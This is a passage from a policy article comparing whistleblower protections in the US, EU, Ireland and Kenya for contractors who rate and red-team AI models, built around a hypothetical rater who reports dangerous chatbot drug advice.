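| California's SB 53 | Probably not | Catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act's transparency rules | Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the developer | Court orders, legal fees and remedies under other state laws |
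| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | A vendor's employees, but not the self-employed | A suspected violation of law | Government, or someone with authority over the worker or power to investigate | A lawsuit for damages, and a penalty of up to $10,000 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | None | No protected route | None |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees and individual contractors | A violation of law or a danger to the public in the employer's own practices | Usually a supervisor first, then a public body | Reinstatement, lost pay and sometimes punitive damages |
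| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Apparently independent contractors; unclear for a vendor's employees | AI dangers and violations of federal law | Government, Congress or managers | Double back pay and legal fees |
| Federal trade-secret immunity | Yes, anyone | A suspected violation of law | An official or a lawyer, in confidence | Immunity from trade-secret claims, but no job protection |
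| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes, including suppliers' staff and the self-employed | A breach of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | The company or an authority; the public in some cases | Compensation and interim relief under national law |
| US nuclear law | Employees of contractors and subcontractors | Violations of nuclear safety law | The employer, the NRC or Congress | Reinstatement, back pay and damages |

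### The developers' own policies

A developer can promise contracted workers more than the law requires. AIWI reports that, as of January 2026, OpenAI was the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy. The policy, published in October 2024 and expanded in January 2026, prohibits retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies. AIWI cautions that the promise may not be legally binding and that it is unclear how independent the people who handle reports are of OpenAI's lawyers and executives.

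The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, has scored them on whether their NDAs and non-disparagement agreements allow reports about safety. According to AIWI, Anthropic received 10 out of 10 for explicitly stating that its agreements do. OpenAI and Google each received 7. Meta and xAI received zero because they had not publicly disclosed any such protection, though they may have some internally. Anthropic had shared details of its whistleblowing policy and promised to publish it.

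These assessments concern employees. None of the five developers is known to have given raters at its vendors a clear right to use its channel for safety concerns. A general ethics line may accept their calls without any promise that the vendor will not dismiss them. Anthropic's statement about NDAs would not necessarily help a vendor's rater, because her NDA may be with the vendor. The developer could solve this by requiring every vendor to include the same exception in its NDAs. Amazon already checks that vendors' employees sign NDAs, so checking what the NDAs allow would add little work.

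Workers also have reason to doubt that an anonymous report will stay anonymous. AIWI lists a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents, and used it to identify employees who could have seen leaked information. A vendor that records screens or keystrokes might identify a rater even more easily, because only one person may have scored the conversation in question.

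### Ana in Texas, Dublin and Nairobi

Suppose Ana, an employee of a vendor, reports the chatbot's advice about warfarin and ibuprofen to her team lead. She hears nothing, so she writes to a government agency and attaches a screenshot. A week later the vendor dismisses her for the report. The chatbot's answer was dangerous but broke no law.

In Texas she has very little protection. Employers there can generally dismiss people for any reason that no law forbids. The main exception made by the courts protects workers dismissed solely for refusing to commit a crime, and the state's whistleblower act covers only public employees. In *Austin v. HealthTrust* (1998), an emergency room nurse said she had lost her job for reporting a colleague who seemed to be under the influence of drugs, and the Texas Supreme Court declined to create a general right for private-sector whistleblowers. A rater who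 warns about a chatbot can hardly expect more protection than the nurse had.

The developer's location in San Francisco doesn't help Ana either, because California's whistleblower laws apply to people whose employment contracts are under California law. She can't use the trade-secret immunity for the screenshot because she doesn't suspect a violation. Her best chance would be federal labour law, if she and her colleagues had asked together for more time to check medical answers.

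Ana could realistically work in Dublin. Silva reports that staff there at the outsourcing firm Covalen, whose services for Meta include AI training, went on strike in January 2026 over union recognition and pay. The EU directive would not help Ana by itself, because nobody has breached EU law. But Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act also covers information that any individual's health or safety is likely to be endangered. It protects agency workers and many self-employed people as well as employees, and an NDA cannot override it.

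The Irish act also lets a worker report directly to another company that is responsible for the problem, so Ana could write to the developer. If she does not know which authority to contact, the Protected Disclosures Commissioner can pass on her report. An employee dismissed for making a protected disclosure can receive up to five years' pay, and a self-employed worker can sue for the harm she suffers.

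Ana would face an unusual difficulty because the Irish act excludes matters that a worker or her employer is responsible for detecting, unless the employer is itself at fault. A rater's job is to detect bad answers, so the vendor could argue that Ana had only done her job. She could reply that her job was to score the answer, and that her report was about the developer leaving a dangerous product in use. The reply seems reasonable, but the outcome might depend on how she had worded her report. The vendor could more easily use its argument against a complaint that "the model gave a bad answer" than against one that "the public is still receiving this advice, and nobody has responded".

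In Nairobi, Ana would have to rely on ordinary employment law. Kenya protects people who report corruption and bribery, but by the end of 2025 its parliament had not passed any of the broader whistleblower bills it had considered. The Employment Act requires the vendor to prove a fair reason for dismissing her, and a complaint against an employer is not a fair reason unless it is irresponsible and baseless. The vendor might dispute that this provision applies, because her complaint is about the client, but it would still have to justify the dismissal. If it could not, a court could award her up to 12 months' pay.

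So Ana may have a better claim in Nairobi than in Texas, although neither place has a general law protecting private-sector whistleblowers. Her contract could remove much of the advantage. If the vendor employs her for a month or two at a time, it can decline to renew her contract. If she is a self-employed platform worker, she probably falls outside the Employment Act. The European AI Office could read a report she sent from Nairobi but could not easily protect her from a Kenyan vendor.

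### The case for covering contractors

AI companies often rely on contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, and this work is likely to uncover dangers. If a law protects a developer's safety team but not outside testers, it depends on the testers' warnings reaching that team intact. Labenz's removal from the GPT-4 red team showed that warnings may not get through intact. METR negotiated the right to publish some of its findings, but an individual rater does not have that bargaining power.

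Protection could also keep some concerns out of the press. AIWI collected six cases of named whistleblowers at AI and other technology companies, and all six had tried internal channels before going outside. It also found 16 cases, from March 2025 to February 2026, in which insiders spoke anonymously to journalists. AIWI selected these cases from public sources, so they do not show how most people behave. Someone without a protected way to tell an official may reasonably prefer a reporter who promises to keep her name secret. If protection led her to the official instead, the developer would have more control over its secrets.

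Excluding contractors also gives developers a way around the law. A company that moves its red-teaming to a vendor reduces the number of people who can claim protection, even if it outsourced for other reasons. In the nuclear industry, outsourcing would not have this effect, because the law protects the people who do the work, whichever company employs them.

### The developers' case about secrets and security

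Developers worry about how many people could reveal valuable information. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that sponsored SB 53, told San Francisco Public Press that companies had pressed Wiener's team about this. He said they were concerned that if too many people have protection, more of them may use it unfairly, and that the developers "want to make sure that their trade secrets are protected". Gandhi supported the bill himself, so his account of the companies' concerns deserves some weight.

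Protecting disclosures while keeping trade secrets safe is harder in some respects with contractors, because a vendor may serve several rival developers and a freelancer may move between developers' projects within a week. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a law protecting every disclosure would let a company obtain a competitor's secrets by hiring someone who knew them. Public disclosure could also endanger people. For example, a red-teamer who posted a working method for getting weapons advice from a model would warn the public but also help criminals.

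These are good reasons not to protect everything a contractor might publish, but much weaker reasons to deny protection for a confidential report to an official. SB 53 already exempts whistleblower reports to the Attorney General from California's public records law, and requires officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing reports on. The same precautions would work for reports from a vendor's red-teamers as well as from OpenAI engineers. Federal trade-secret law already gives contractors immunity when they confidentially report violations of law, and extending that immunity to reports of serious dangers would be a fairly small change.

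A more practical objection is that there could be too many reports. Hundreds of thousands of people label data, and many of them see bad answers every day. If each could send every low-scoring answer to the Attorney General, the office would not find the important reports. A law could limit the number by protecting only reports of a substantial and specific danger, as New York does, and by asking workers to report to the vendor or developer first unless the danger is urgent.

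The official who receives the report must also be able to act on it. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. An official could still ask the developer whether it knew about the warfarin answer, which Ana could not do through the comment box.
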